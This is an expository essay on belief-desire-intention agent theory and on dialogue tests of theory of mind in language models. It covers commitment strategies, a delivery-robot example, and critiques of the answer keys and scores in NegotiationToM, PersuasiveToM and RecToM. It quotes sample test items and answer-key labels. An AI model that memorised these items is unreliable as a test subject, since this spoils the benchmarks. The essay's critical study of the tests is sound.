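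A goal in this sense is narrower than a desire, because Rao and Georgeff require goals to be consistent. In *BDI Agents* (1995), they call the second state "desire" and say that desires may conflict, but also adopt an axiom that makes desires consistent. A tester who uses a BDI program's "desires" as an answer key should therefore check whether the program stores everything the agent would like or only the goals it has adopted.

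How long an intention lasts depends on the agent's commitment strategy. In Rao and Georgeff's notation, ◇φ means that φ is true at some point, "inevitable" means on every future path, "optional" means on at least one, and U means "until". Each strategy is an axiom of the form

INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) → inevitable [INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) U R]

where R is the condition that releases the agent from its intention:

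- **Blind:** R is BEL(φ). The agent keeps the intention until it believes it has succeeded.
- **Single-minded:** R is BEL(φ) ∨ ¬BEL(optional ◇φ). The agent may also give up when it no longer believes success is possible.
- **Open-minded:** R is BEL(φ) ∨ ¬GOAL(optional ◇φ). The agent may also give up when success is no longer among its goals.

According to Rao and Georgeff, Cohen and Levesque's fanatically committed agent is a single-minded agent with true beliefs, and their relativised commitment corresponds to open-mindedness.

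### A delivery robot in the loop

The 1995 paper turns the theory into a loop that a computer can run. Imagine a robot that carries parcels around an office building. Its programmers have given it a library of plans, each with a triggering event, a precondition, and a body that lists actions and subgoals. One plan covers deliveries. Two others cover getting to Room 12, either along the corridor or, more slowly, across the courtyard. A request comes in to take a parcel to Room 12, and the loop runs as follows:

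1. The option generator reads the queue of events, finds the request and lists the plans that fit it.
2. The deliberator selects the delivery plan.
3. The program adds this plan to the robot's intentions, which it stores as a stack.
4. The robot carries out an action if one is due. None is due yet, because the delivery plan begins with a subgoal, getting to Room 12. On a later pass, the program chooses the corridor plan for this and puts it on top of the stack, and the robot starts driving.
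5. The program adds any new external events to the queue, such as a sensor reading that shows a closed door.
6. It deletes desires and intentions that have been fulfilled.
7. It deletes those that have become impossible, and returns to step 1.

In one case, the corridor closes while the robot is on its way. In a second, the corridor stays open but the recipient cancels the order, and a robot willing to change its goals no longer has the delivery as a goal.

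| Strategy | The corridor closes | The parcel is no longer wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | Keeps trying the corridor | Delivers it anyway |
| Single-minded | Goes across the courtyard | Delivers it anyway |
| Open-minded | Goes across the courtyard | Abandons the delivery |

Rao and Georgeff's axioms don't allow an agent to intend what it believes to be impossible, so the blindly committed robot can keep its intention to drive down the corridor only by refusing to believe that the corridor is closed. The axioms also assume that no agent keeps an intention forever. Since the robot gives up an intention only when it believes it has succeeded, it must eventually come to believe that it has driven down the corridor, even if the door never opens.

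The single-minded robot gives up the corridor but not the delivery, because it still believes it can reach Room 12 another way. The open-minded robot does the same because an agent can't have a goal it believes to be out of reach. When it learns of the closure, it loses the goal of using the corridor and therefore drops the intention. If the courtyard were shut too, both robots would give up the delivery.

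The robot behaves the same way under every strategy when nothing disturbs the delivery, so an observer can't tell which strategy it has. Closing the corridor distinguishes the blind robot from the other two, and cancelling the order distinguishes the open-minded one. Designers can also mix strategies. Rao and Georgeff suggest an agent that is open-minded about its ends but single-minded about the means it has chosen.

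The last two steps of the loop, as printed, fit single-minded commitment. Part of OASIS, an air-traffic system on trial at Sydney airport in 1995, also fit it. OASIS ran up to seventy or eighty agents at once. The agent that scheduled landings kept to its chosen sequence until it believed that all the aircraft had landed, or no longer believed that the next one could arrive at its assigned time. Under decision theory, it would have recalculated the sequence whenever the wind changed, even if every aircraft could still arrive on time.

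### Does the patient intend the pain?

Bratman's Strategic Bomber foresees that he will kill the children but doesn't intend to. Logicians discuss the same problem using the example of a patient who intends to have a tooth filled and is certain that it will hurt. A logic is wrong if it implies that she intends the pain.

Cohen and Levesque's theory has trouble with this case because an agent's chosen worlds must be among those it believes possible. If the filling hurts in every world the patient believes possible, it also hurts in every world she chooses, so pain becomes one of her goals. So does everything else she thinks inevitable, such as the sun rising. Cohen and Levesque answer that the pain is not a *persistent* goal, because she could drop the goal if she heard of a painless method, without first believing that the pain had come or that it never would. Rao and Georgeff object that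 this answer works only if she might change her mind about fillings. If she will always believe that they hurt, she still intends the pain.

Their own solution is to let an agent's goal worlds include some that don't match any world it believes possible. If the tooth is filled painlessly in even one of these, the patient's goal worlds don't all include pain, so pain isn't a goal. She can still take the pain into account and bring a painkiller. The drawback is that she aims for some worlds she is sure can't happen.

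The solution also gives an observer little help. The logic is consistent with the patient not intending the pain, but it doesn't determine whether she does. It can describe both of Bratman's bombers, but it leaves out the differences in planning and conduct that he used to tell them apart.

Another problem is that in Rao and Georgeff's logic, an agent intends everything that follows logically from what it intends. A robot that intends to deliver a parcel therefore also intends to either deliver the parcel or burn down the building. Rao and Georgeff acknowledge the general problem, called logical omniscience, which most logics of this type share. The program avoids it by storing intentions as a stack of plans. The delivery robot may know that it will block the corridor for people walking behind it, but its stack contains no plan for blocking the corridor.

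### Inferring a program's states from its actions

A system can behave as a BDI design requires without storing beliefs, desires and intentions separately. Rao and Georgeff recommended storing them separately because doing so makes a system easier for people to build, check and communicate with. A tester can also read what is stored to see whether an observer guessed it correctly.

Sindlar, Dastani and colleagues (2008) proposed a method for inferring an agent's goals and beliefs from its actions in *Mental State Abduction of BDI-Based Agents*, published in the workshop volume *Declarative Agent Languages and Technologies VI*. They hoped to make characters in computer games more believable by having them respond to what other characters seem to want. Abduction means reasoning from an observation to something that would explain it. Someone who sees wet grass may infer that it has rained, and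 may have to withdraw the inference on noticing a sprinkler. An agent's rules specify which goal and belief lead it to adopt which plan. The observer uses these rules in reverse, looking for plans that could have produced the actions it has seen and then identifying the goals and beliefs that the rules link to those plans.

Sindlar, Dastani and Meyer (2011), in *Programming Mental State Abduction*, implemented the method and illustrated it with a character from an imaginary game like *The Sims*. The character has two rules:

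- If it wants to see a film and believes that one is playing, it enters the mall, withdraws cash if it believes it has none, and watches the film.
- If it wants a book and believes either that there is a good one or that no film is playing, it enters the mall, withdraws cash if it believes it has none, and buys the book.

When the character enters the mall, the observer can't tell which rule it is following. It may want to see a film and believe that one is playing. Or it may want a book and believe that there is a good one, that no film is playing, or both. If it then watches a film, only the first explanation fits. The observer can also conclude that the character believed it had cash, since it didn't stop to withdraw any. If it had withdrawn cash instead, the observer would have learned that the character believed it had none, but would still not know whether it had come for a film or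 a book.

This works because the observer, unlike a person, knows every rule the character follows and sees each action without ambiguity. The character also carries out one plan at a time and acts only in pursuit of its goals. Under these conditions, if the observer sees all the actions, the true explanation is always among its candidates. The 2008 method also allows for missed actions, while the 2011 implementation assumes there are none. Sindlar and colleagues prove that the implementation finds exactly the explanations their definition allows, but they don't test experimentally how often an observer guesses right. Unlike statistical approaches, the method doesn't rank the remaining candidates by probability.

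The observer mostly recovers beliefs and goals. The nearest thing to an intention is the rule the character has applied, and Sindlar and colleagues remark that their method is better described as inferring applied rules. From the rule, the observer can tell which plan the character has adopted, but not what would make the character give it up. The 2008 paper allows an agent to discard a plan for any reason, so the method does not need to infer the agent's commitment strategy. Such an observer could correctly infer that the delivery robot means to take a parcel to Room 12 without knowing whether it would turn back if the recipient cancelled.

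### What the programs leave out

Bratman's planners work out the missing steps in their plans themselves, whereas a BDI program of Rao and Georgeff's kind looks for a suitable plan in a library that somebody has already written. If both routes to Room 12 are closed, the delivery robot can't decide to ask a passer-by to carry the parcel unless a programmer thought of that beforehand. In OASIS, an aircraft could often have met its arrival time in several ways, such as flying low at full speed, but the designers had done part of the practical reasoning in advance by including only the most fuel-efficient ones in its library.

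Bratman and colleagues distinguished the recipes an agent knows from the plans it has adopted, and used "plan" only for the latter. They also listed what their design still lacked, including procedures for noticing gaps in a plan, monitoring plans as beliefs change and deciding when to override the filter. Rao and Georgeff's 1991 logic covers how an agent keeps or drops its intentions, but leaves out how it forms them through deliberation and how it modifies or reconsiders them. Bratman weighed the effort of reconsidering, whereas in the logic's three commitment strategies the designer selects a fixed condition for dropping an intention.

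The practical version of the 1995 system also simplifies beliefs for speed, storing only plain facts about the present, with no "or" or "if". It can record that the parcel is in Room 12, but not that the parcel is in either Room 12 or Room 14.

These simplifications help make the stored states easy to check. When a tester asks what the robot intends, the correct answer is the name of a plan that someone wrote before the robot was switched on. A person who has decided to get home by Sunday evening but hasn't yet thought about how may have no such plan for an observer to find.

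## How do dialogue tests ask about beliefs and desires, and how do models score?

A tester can look up a delivery robot's intentions in its stored plans, but two people dividing firewood keep no such record. The right answers for a test based on their conversation usually come from readers, who judge what each speaker wants and believes. Three such tests cite Bratman's 1987 book and ask separately about beliefs, desires and intentions. The belief and desire questions look more straightforward than the intention questions, which mostly classify what a speaker is doing with an utterance and have their own problems.

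### Conversations instead of invented stories

In *NegotiationToM*, Chan, Cheng and colleagues (2024) object that most earlier tests use games or stories generated from templates, whose patterns can give the answers away. People in real conversations speak in more varied ways and reveal what they want gradually, so a reader has to keep revising their guesses. Negotiators also have a practical reason to work out what the other side wants.

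Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *PersuasiveToM*, add that stories like Sally and Anne's are about where objects are and leave out attitudes, such as reluctance, that shift as people talk. They also find the negotiation test too narrow because its speakers are equals who bargain over three goods, whereas a persuader and the person being persuaded have different roles and states of mind. Li, Shi and Deng, in *RecToM* (AAAI 2026), make a similar complaint about stories in which people enter rooms and move things. They instead chose conversations in which one person recommends films to another.

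Chan and colleagues took 395 dialogues from CaSiNo, a collection in which pairs of people play campsite neighbours and divide three packages each of food, water and firewood. After each round, the model has to say which items a speaker gives high, medium and low priority, and how that speaker thinks the other ranks them. The belief question reads "what is the high preference for items Agent 1 thinks Agent 2 is?", and the options are water, food, firewood and "not given". Five graduate students wrote the answer key by reading each dialogue up to the round in question. Their agreement was 79% on Fleiss's kappa, which discounts matches expected by chance. They agreed most on top priorities and least on middle ones.

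The negotiations were already public, so a model could have been trained on them. Chan and colleagues gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 the openings of 100 dialogues and asked for the next lines. No continuation matched the original, which makes such training less likely but, as the researchers acknowledge, doesn't rule it out.

PersuasiveToM has 525 dialogues, fifteen from each of 35 areas of life. In the printed example, Bob tries to get Alice to join a tour of a botanical garden when she would rather go shopping. The test has two forms of question:

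- **Desire:** Is Alice likely to join the tour?
- **Belief:** What will Bob believe Alice's attitude towards the tour to be?

The dialogues come from DailyPersuasion, which Yu and colleagues list among datasets synthesised with language models, so the test replaces invented stories with invented conversations. To produce the correct answers for the desire questions, three graduate students labelled the persuadee's desire in 25 dialogues, and DeepSeek-V3 labelled the rest using a prompt designed to match its answers to theirs. Agreement (kappa) was 76% in a sample of 100 dialogues. For the belief questions, Yu and colleagues adapted the source dialogues' labels for the speakers' tone.

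RecToM's 336 dialogues come from ReDial, a collection of conversations about films. In 253 of them, the person looking for a film (the "seeker") turns down one suggestion and later accepts another. In the other 83, the seeker accepts none. Li and colleagues test desire by asking whether the seeker is likely to watch a particular film. They test belief by asking what attitude the recommender believes the seeker has towards the film, with seven possible answers. Two PhD students labelled the correct answers and a third settled disagreements. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.79.

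### How the models scored

The table gives scores for models that answered without writing out their reasoning first. GPT-4 is the June 2023 version, and GPT-4o is from 2024.

| Test | Question | Chance | Model | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NegotiationToM | A speaker's desires (all three ranks) | 2% | GPT-4: 63% | 91% |
| NegotiationToM | A speaker's beliefs (all three ranks) | 2% | GPT-4: 58% | 91% |
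| PersuasiveToM | The persuader's desire | 50% | GPT-4o: 99% | 100% |
| PersuasiveToM | The persuadee's desire | 33% | GPT-4o: 50% | 85% |
| PersuasiveToM | The persuader's belief | 25% | GPT-4o: 89% | 92% |
| PersuasiveToM | The persuadee's belief | 25% | GPT-4o: 80% | 88% |
| RecToM | The seeker's desire | 50% | GPT-4o: 92% | 98% |
| RecToM | The recommender's belief | 14% | GPT-4o: 75% | 97% |

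A model scores on a NegotiationToM question only if it gets all three ranks right. With four options for each rank, random choice would succeed one time in 64. Because no item can hold two ranks and any two ranks settle the third, only sixteen answers are possible, and guessing among them would succeed about 6% of the time. GPT-4 did far better than that. ChatGPT got only 19% on desire and 13% on belief, and Claude 2.1, Anthropic's model of late 2023, got 45% and 39%. Getting every question right across a whole conversation was much harder. Even with step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 did so for desire in only 18% of conversations and for belief in 14%, while people managed 75% for both.

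In PersuasiveToM, the persuader wants the same thing throughout, so a model needs to do little more than recognise who is persuading whom. The persuadee's desire changes, and Yu and colleagues found that models usually recognised her refusal at the start and her agreement at the end, but made more mistakes while she was wavering.

GPT-4o's 50% on this question is still strange, because it had the best direct-answer scores of the eight models on the persuader's desire and on both belief questions. On the persuadee's desire it came last, behind several small open models. It may have distinguished "neutral" from "not likely" differently from DeepSeek-V3, which wrote most of the answer key. The two labels are hard to tell apart. In the second turn of the printed example, Alice says the tour sounds interesting but may not be worth giving up shopping for, and the key has "neutral". In the third,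 she says it sounds intriguing but she still wants to go shopping, and the key has "not likely".

Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step raised its score on questions about the persuadee's desire from 50% to 69%. But the share of dialogues in which it answered all of these questions correctly fell from 19% to 7%. People did so in 61% of dialogues.

In RecToM, step-by-step reasoning raised the belief scores of all five models and lowered all five desire scores. DeepSeek-V3, for example, rose from 70% to 79% on belief and fell from 86% to 76% on desire. Li and colleagues conclude that the technique brings limited and inconsistent benefits. That is true of the test as a whole, but the effects on belief and desire were each in the same direction for every model. The difference could be due to the form of the questions. To answer the belief question, a model has to combine several facts about a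 film, and writing them down may help, whereas the desire question needs only a yes or a no.

A model that tends to answer yes can also score well on a yes-or-no question if yes is usually correct. On another yes-or-no question in RecToM, about whether a conversational strategy would be effective, the models answered yes about 93% of the time and correctly answered no in only about 7% of the cases where they should have. A desire score of 92% would therefore be more informative alongside the score for always answering yes.

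### Wanting to see a film and being likely to watch it

All three groups define desire much as Malle and Knobe do, as a state that motivates action without committing anyone to it. Chan and colleagues ask what a speaker prioritizes, which fits this definition well because a camper can want firewood most and still go home without any.

The other two groups ask whether someone is "likely to" do something, which requires predicting behaviour, and what people are likely to do can differ from what they want. A woman may want to see a three-hour film but be unlikely to watch it because she has to get up at five. Her neighbour may be likely to sit through a film he doesn't want to see because his children chose it. Malle and Knobe suggested that intentions predict what someone will do better than desires, so a question about likelihood may be closer to a question about intention.

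The answer scale also can't represent conflicting desires. Alice wants to go shopping and has some interest in the garden, much as Bratman could want both to play basketball and to finish a paper. A scale from "not likely" through "neutral" to "likely" records at best how the two desires balance, so "neutral" could describe someone who badly wants to do both or someone who doesn't care about either.

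RecToM's printed example shows that likelihood and desire can be only loosely related. The seeker hasn't seen *Elf* but loves *Home Alone*, and the answer key marks the seeker as likely to watch *Home Alone*. Someone who loves a film has presumably seen it already, and may have asked for a recommendation to find something new. The key could still be right, since people do rewatch Christmas films. But the annotators judged from the conversation, and Alice is fictional, so neither key is based on what anyone later did. A model's answer is therefore marked wrong when it differs from a reader's prediction.

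These questions test whether a model can judge how receptive someone is to a proposal, which is useful for tasks such as recommending films. But a model could score highly without distinguishing between what the person wants, what she expects and what she has decided.

### Beliefs that are never mistaken

Because Sally is wrong about where the marble is, a child can't pass the false-belief task by reporting its actual location. Most of the belief questions in the dialogue tests seem to lack this safeguard.

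In the negotiation that Chan and colleagues print in full, each speaker's belief about the other's priorities matches the other's desire label in all four rounds. A model could therefore answer the belief questions correctly by reporting what the other speaker wants, ignoring what the first speaker believes.

One example can't establish whether this holds in all 395 dialogues, and the other evidence is indirect. People scored 91.14% on both desire and belief, and 75.44% on both for whole conversations, as one would expect if they were giving the same answers twice. But the annotators agreed with one another slightly more about top-priority beliefs (85%) than about top-priority desires (83%), so they didn't just copy one set of labels into the other. Comparing the two sets across the dataset would settle the question, and models could then be scored separately on any questions where the labels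 differ.

Small models do respond differently to the two questions. Li, Shi and Deng (2026), in *CoSToM*, a later paper by the team behind RecToM, ran NegotiationToM on Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta. The model scored 45% on what the second speaker wants, but only 20% on what the first speaker thinks the second wants. If the two questions have the same correct answers throughout the test, as they do in the printed example, then adding the words "Agent 1 thinks" lowered the model's score by more than half. That would be a real weakness in handling nested questions, since the model had already found much of the information it needed.

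Each participant in the CaSiNo negotiations received an order of priorities beforehand. A camper who most needed firewood could pretend to want food, and a neighbour who believed her would hold a false belief. Chan and colleagues knew the assigned priorities but based their questions on what the dialogue had revealed so far. Their test therefore counts a successful bluff as a real desire and the neighbour's belief in it as correct.

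The printed example contains such a case. After the third round, the answer key lists food as the second speaker's highest priority and firewood as his next. After the fourth, the order is reversed. His assigned priorities never changed, so at least one of these labels must differ from them. In the round where it does, the first speaker's labelled belief about those priorities is also false, because it contains the same mistake as the desire label.

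Chan and colleagues had a sensible reason for not basing the answer key on assigned priorities. Nobody can infer a priority from a conversation in which the speaker hasn't yet mentioned it, so such a key would penalise a model for failing to guess. A tester could instead use the revealed order as the key for what the listener believes and the assigned order as the record of what the speaker wants, then pick out the rounds where the two conflict.

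PersuasiveToM's belief labels raise a similar doubt. If the right answer to what Bob believes about Alice's attitude comes from a label for Alice's tone, the test can't include cases where Bob misreads her. Some of the tone labels also don't describe attitudes to the proposal. In the third turn, the answer key gives "informative" as Alice's belief about Bob's attitude towards the tour, but that word describes how he is talking.

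RecToM's answer key for the belief questions combines three facts about each film: who suggested it, whether the seeker has seen it, and whether the seeker liked it or accepted the suggestion. Li and colleagues describe these as dimensions of the seeker's desire when explaining how they labelled the data, but as dimensions of the recommender's belief when explaining the belief questions. Only the third has much to do with desire, and the first can be checked in the transcript. To answer the belief question, a model has to keep track of what the seeker said and assume that the recommender was listening. This takes some care because the conversations cover five films on average, but it doesn't require the model to distinguish what the recommender believes from what is true.

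### One question in three forms

Chan and colleagues also tested how much the scores depend on question format by asking GPT-4 and ChatGPT about the same dialogues in three ways. In the combined form, the questions about high, medium and low priority came together. In the individual form, they came one at a time. In the ranking form, the model had to give the whole order in a single answer.

| Model | State | Combined | Individual | Ranking |
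|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Desire | 63% | 40% | 20% |
| GPT-4 | Belief | 58% | 37% | 17% |
| ChatGPT | Desire | 19% | 9% | 3% |
| ChatGPT | Belief | 13% | 12% | 9% |

GPT-4's scores on desire questions differ by 43 percentage points between its best and worst formats, compared with a 28-point gap between its best format and the human score. The speakers' mental states were the same in every format, so most of the variation must come from something other than the ability to infer what they want. The combined format gave the best results, and Chan and colleagues used it for their main comparison.

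In one of its mistakes in the individual form, GPT-4 correctly said that a speaker wanted water most and food least. When asked for the medium priority, it answered that the conversation gave no information about it. There are only three items, so the answer had to be firewood, which GPT-4 failed to deduce by elimination. Because the scoring is all or nothing, it got no credit for the two ranks it had inferred correctly.

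The answer "not given" is also defensible on a literal reading, since the speaker may never have mentioned firewood. But a person filling in the annotators' template would probably see the three ranks together and fill in all of them, as GPT-4 did more often in the combined form.

Bloom and German argued that children can fail the false-belief task for reasons unrelated to understanding minds, and the same objection applies here. As a control, the tester could say that of three boxes the red one is heaviest and the blue one lightest, and ask which is in the middle. If a model fails this, it has trouble with elimination, and its score on medium priorities is weak evidence about mental-state inference. Scoring each rank separately would also show where the errors fall. Chan and colleagues found that models commonly chose an item at random when the speakers hadn't yet revealed any preference,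 which is a different problem from missing a deduction.

### What newer models do

Most of these scores come from models that are two or three years old, and there appear to be few published results for the leading models of 2026 on the original three tests. The 2026 results in *CoSToM* cover small models from 2024. On NegotiationToM's desire questions, Llama-3-8B scored 40% for one speaker and 45% for the other. The much larger Llama-2-70B scored 24% in the 2024 paper, so small models improved a good deal within a generation.

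Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026) relabelled PersuasiveToM's dialogues and kept 504 of them for *Think Thrice Before You Speak*, which has the closest thing to a current result for that test. A language model proposed labels, and people who had passed a qualifying test corrected them. The new rule for desire is more explicit than the original. It uses the positive and negative things the persuadee has said about the proposal, including any earlier objection that the persuader hasn't dealt with. The persuadee is willing if only positive statements remain, unwilling if only negative ones remain, and hesitant if both do. By this rule, Alice should be hesitant when she says that the tour sounds intriguing but she still wants to go shopping, though the original answer key had her as not likely to join.

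With these labels, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro each got the persuadee's desire right 72% of the time. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model from 2024, got 66%. Llama-3.1-8B got 34%, about chance level, although it had scored 70% on the original test. The new test differs in its labels, question wording and selection of dialogues, so the drop can't be attributed to any one of them. But a model's score depends heavily on how the tester defines "the persuadee's desire".

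Ma and colleagues also had models describe the persuadee's beliefs in their own words, and the scores fell to 22% for GPT-5 and 18% for Gemini 3 Pro. There are reasons to doubt these scores. GPT-5 was the grader, and it gave a full point for an answer with the right polarity (positive or negative) and the right reasons, and half a point for the right polarity alone. A score of 22% therefore means that GPT-5 got the polarity right at most 44% of the time. Yet it got 72% of the desire labels right, and those come from the same positive and negative statements. Qwen-3-8B, a small open model, scored higher than GPT-5 on belief, at 39%. A turn has almost two labelled beliefs on average, so an answer that mentions only one of them might fail to match. People need to check the grading before anyone concludes that GPT-5 can't infer a persuadee's beliefs.

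Results on other tests don't settle how a late-2026 model would do on dialogue tests. A study in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked OpenAI models how likely a character was to look in each of several containers after someone had moved an object. In every condition, GPT-5 assigned almost all the probability to the container where the character believed the object was. GPT-4o-mini assigned that container only 12% to 35%. GPT-4o's scores on the dialogue tests may therefore not predict how its successors would score.

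But newer models aren't always better. In *Jev-ToM*, Chung, Chan and colleagues (2026) compared twelve models on more than 11,000 questions from nine other tests of mental-state inference. GPT-5.6-Luna, released in 2026, averaged 70.9%, while a version of GPT-3.5 from 2023 averaged 71.6%. The generative models had to answer with only an option's label, which may have lowered the scores of those that do best when they can reason first. Chung and colleagues also put goals, desires and intentions into one category, so their results can't show whether a model that recognises what someone wants also recognises what that person has decided to do.

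### States assigned in advance

Researchers can avoid relying on readers' judgements by deciding what a speaker believes and wants before the conversation starts. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *ToM-agent*, did this with two language-model agents. It worked as follows:

1. A model read a dialogue from an existing collection, either of people seeking emotional support or of people asking for charitable donations. It proposed several sets of beliefs, desires and intentions that could lie behind one speaker's words.
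2. The program chose one set at random and gave it to the first agent, which spoke accordingly.
3. The second agent, which couldn't see the set, kept up to three guesses about it, each with a level of confidence.
4. In the improved version of the method, the second agent also used its best guess to predict the first agent's next reply. It compared the prediction with the actual reply and revised its guesses.
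5. The conversation ended when the first agent judged that the other had understood it, or after ten turns.

Three people then compared the final guesses with the assigned states in 100 conversations for each setting. Yang and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and run from 0 to 1. (Their column headings for F1 and recall appear to be swapped; the figures here are the ones that fit the formula.)

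| GPT-4's guesses | Belief | Desire |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional support, basic method | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Emotional support, with predicted replies | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Donations, basic method | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Donations, with predicted replies | 0.47 | 0.51 |

Comparing predictions with real replies helped in all four cases. The absolute scores are less informative because there is no chance level or human score to compare them with. Raters scored similarity from 0 to 5, and the paper says a guess counted as a match if its average was above 0.25. Unless that threshold is a misprint, a guess could count as a match with almost no resemblance to the assigned state.

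The design is promising because, as with a BDI program, the tester has a record of the first agent's state that doesn't depend on anyone's reading of the conversation, and the second agent's guesses can be checked against it. The first agent can also hold an unusual belief, which keeps the second from succeeding through common sense. Yang and colleagues had a model reverse some of the proposed states for this reason. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) applies the same principle to bargaining, scoring an agent's guesses against the other side's private preferences. NegotiationToM's assigned priorities would have allowed the same comparison.

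However, the record of the first agent's beliefs is less reliable than a BDI program's. A delivery robot's program loop makes it act on its stored plan, while a language model has only a description of a belief in its prompt and may not speak consistently with it. Yang and colleagues found it difficult to get their agents to express personal beliefs that went against common sense. If the first agent has been told that it distrusts charities but talks like a sympathetic donor, the second agent will guess wrong even if it draws reasonable inferences from the conversation. Testers can check for this by showing the conversations to people and excluding those in which nobody can find the assigned belief.

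## What do the intention questions in these tests measure?

NegotiationToM, PersuasiveToM and RecToM also ask about intention, and these questions depart furthest from Bratman's theory. The model sees one utterance from a conversation and has to choose what the speaker intended by it. The researchers mostly took the answer options from existing lists of things people do when they negotiate, persuade or recommend films, and presented them as intentions.

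### From dialogue strategies to intentions

Chan and colleagues define intention as a mental state that a person forms by planning rationally towards a goal, and they treat a negotiator's strategy as this planning. The CaSiNo dialogues already had a strategy label for each utterance, so they wrote one intention for each strategy, except that they merged arguments about the speaker's own needs with arguments about her companions' needs. This reduced ten strategies to nine intentions.

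The table gives an example of each. Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha for three annotators, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The last column gives the best F1 score any model achieved on that label, with or without step-by-step reasoning.

| Strategy | Intention | Example | Agreement | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small talk | Build rapport | "Hello, how are you today?" | 0.81 | 62% |
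| Empathy | Show empathy | "Oh I wouldn't want for you to freeze" | 0.42 | 30% |
| Coordination | Promote coordination | "Let's try to make a deal that benefits us both!" | 0.42 | 28% |
| Vouching for fairness | Call for fairness | "That would leave me with no water." | 0.62 | 46% |
| Undervaluing the partner | Undermine the other's requirements | "Do you have help carrying all that extra firewood? Could be heavy?" | 0.72 | 17% |
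| Eliciting preferences | Discover the other's preferences | "What supplies do you prefer to take the most of?" | 0.77 | 41% |
| Own need or others' need | Describe a need | "we got kids on this trip, they need food too." | 0.75 (own), 0.89 (others') | 61% |
| No need | Point out that an item isn't needed | "We have plenty of water to spare." | 0.77 | 28% |
| Non-strategic | No clear intention | "Hello, I need supplies for the trip!" | not given | 40% |

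One camper, for example, says that an offer would leave her with no water. The annotators label this as vouching for fairness, because she is appealing to fairness for her own benefit, and the mapping turns that label into an intention to call for fairness. She never uses the word "fair", so a model has to infer the purpose of her remark. *XToM* (Chan, Yim and colleagues, 2025) reuses these labels in Chinese, German, French and Japanese, so any fault in the mapping carries over to the newer test.

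Yu and colleagues wrote one intention for each of the psychologist Robert Cialdini's six principles of persuasion: reciprocity, scarcity, consensus, authority, commitment and consistency, and liking. In the second turn of the conversation about the botanical garden, Bob tells Alice that the flowers there are incredibly rare. The source dataset labels his strategy as emphasising rarity, which falls under scarcity, so the correct answer is that Bob intends to make the other person feel that the experience or the objects are unique or scarce. As with the persuadee's desires, DeepSeek-V3 produced most of the answer key.

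In RecToM, Li and colleagues define intention as a "deliberate commitment to perform an action", which is close to Bratman's view, but their questions are about the purpose behind each utterance. Their labels come from an earlier scheme for classifying conversations about recommendations. The recommender has five coarse intentions, which divide into ten fine ones, and the seeker has four, which divide into sixteen. When a seeker opens with "Hi can you help me find a movie to watch", the coarse labels are greeting and asking for a recommendation. The fine labels also specify that the request is in the first query rather than a later one, which a model can work out from the utterance's position in the transcript.

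### Scores for single utterances and whole conversations

| Test | Whose intention | Correct answer | Chance | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NegotiationToM | Either speaker | One or more of 9 (micro F1) | not given | Claude 2.1: 40% | 84% |
| PersuasiveToM | The persuader | One of 6 | 17% | GPT-4o: 46% | 78% |
| PersuasiveToM | The persuadee | One of 4 | 25% | GPT-4o: 89% | 95% |
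| RecToM | The recommender, coarse | Exact set from 5 | 3% | DeepSeek-V3: 46% | 86% |
| RecToM | The recommender, fine | Exact set from 10 | 0.1% | DeepSeek-V3: 33% | 64% |
| RecToM | The seeker, coarse | Exact set from 4 | 7% | GPT-4o: 64% | 83% |
| RecToM | The seeker, fine | Exact set from 16 | under 0.01% | DeepSeek-V3: 33% | 60% |

Five models, each run with and without step-by-step reasoning, averaged 28% on the recommender's fine-grained labels. All these models date from 2023 to 2025.

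Micro F1 gives partial credit. Precision is the share of the labels the model chose that are correct, recall is the share of the correct labels that it chose, and F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Suppose the correct labels for an utterance are building rapport and discovering preferences, and a model chooses both but adds showing empathy and promoting coordination. Its precision is 50%, its recall is 100% and its F1 is 67%. Micro F1 is calculated from the pooled choices for all utterances, so common labels count for more than rare ones.

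GPT-4 did much better than ChatGPT on the desire questions in NegotiationToM but worse on the intention questions (30% against 34%). This could mean that inferring intentions is a separate ability, but Chan and colleagues found that all the models tended to choose too many labels, which lowers precision even when a model understands the speaker well.

They also report a joint score, which counts a success only when the desire, belief and intention questions are all answered correctly for the same part of a conversation. The best model, Claude 2.1, succeeded in 3.7% of cases and people in 44%. The human figure is surprisingly low, given that people answered the desire and belief questions correctly 91% of the time each. Even if their mistakes on the two never coincided, they got both right in at least 82% of cases. In at least 38% of all cases, then, they got both right but missed the exact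 combination of intention labels, so the joint score mostly measures how often someone finds that combination.

Chan and colleagues' consistency score requires correct answers throughout a conversation, and every model scored zero on intention. They explain that an utterance can have several labels, so a model rarely gets every combination right. A conversation has about twelve utterances. Someone who chose the exact combination of labels for 60% of utterances, with randomly scattered mistakes, would get only about one of the test's 395 conversations entirely right. Chan and colleagues give no human score for comparison.

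GPT-4o, by contrast, answered every question about the persuadee's intentions correctly in 66% of PersuasiveToM dialogues. But each dialogue has only about four such questions, each with a single correct answer. A model that is right 89% of the time would get about 63% of dialogues entirely right even if its answers were independent of one another. Neither result shows whether a model can follow an intention from one turn to the next.

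### Does a correct label show a grasp of commitment?

The main objection to these questions concerns what a correct answer would prove:

1. In Bratman's sense, an intention persists unless something gives the person reason to reopen it, and it constrains what else she plans.
2. An observer who infers such an intention should therefore have expectations about what she will do later, which options she will ignore and what might change her mind.
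3. The labels in these tests name the purpose of an utterance that the speaker has already made.
4. An observer can identify that purpose without expecting anything in particular about her later conduct. A camper who proposes a deal that benefits both sides is promoting coordination, even if she demands all the firewood a minute later.
5. So a machine can choose the correct label without any grasp of commitment.

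A defender of the tests could justify the name "intention question" by pointing out that one of the two senses of intention concerns what someone is doing now. The camper who asks what her neighbour needs is asking on purpose, and people ordinarily call such a purpose an intention. The objection still stands, though, because a person can do something intentionally without intending to do it, as Bratman's video-game case suggests. Saying "Hello, how are you today?" may be as automatic as catching a ball, but the correct label for it in the test is an intention to build rapport.

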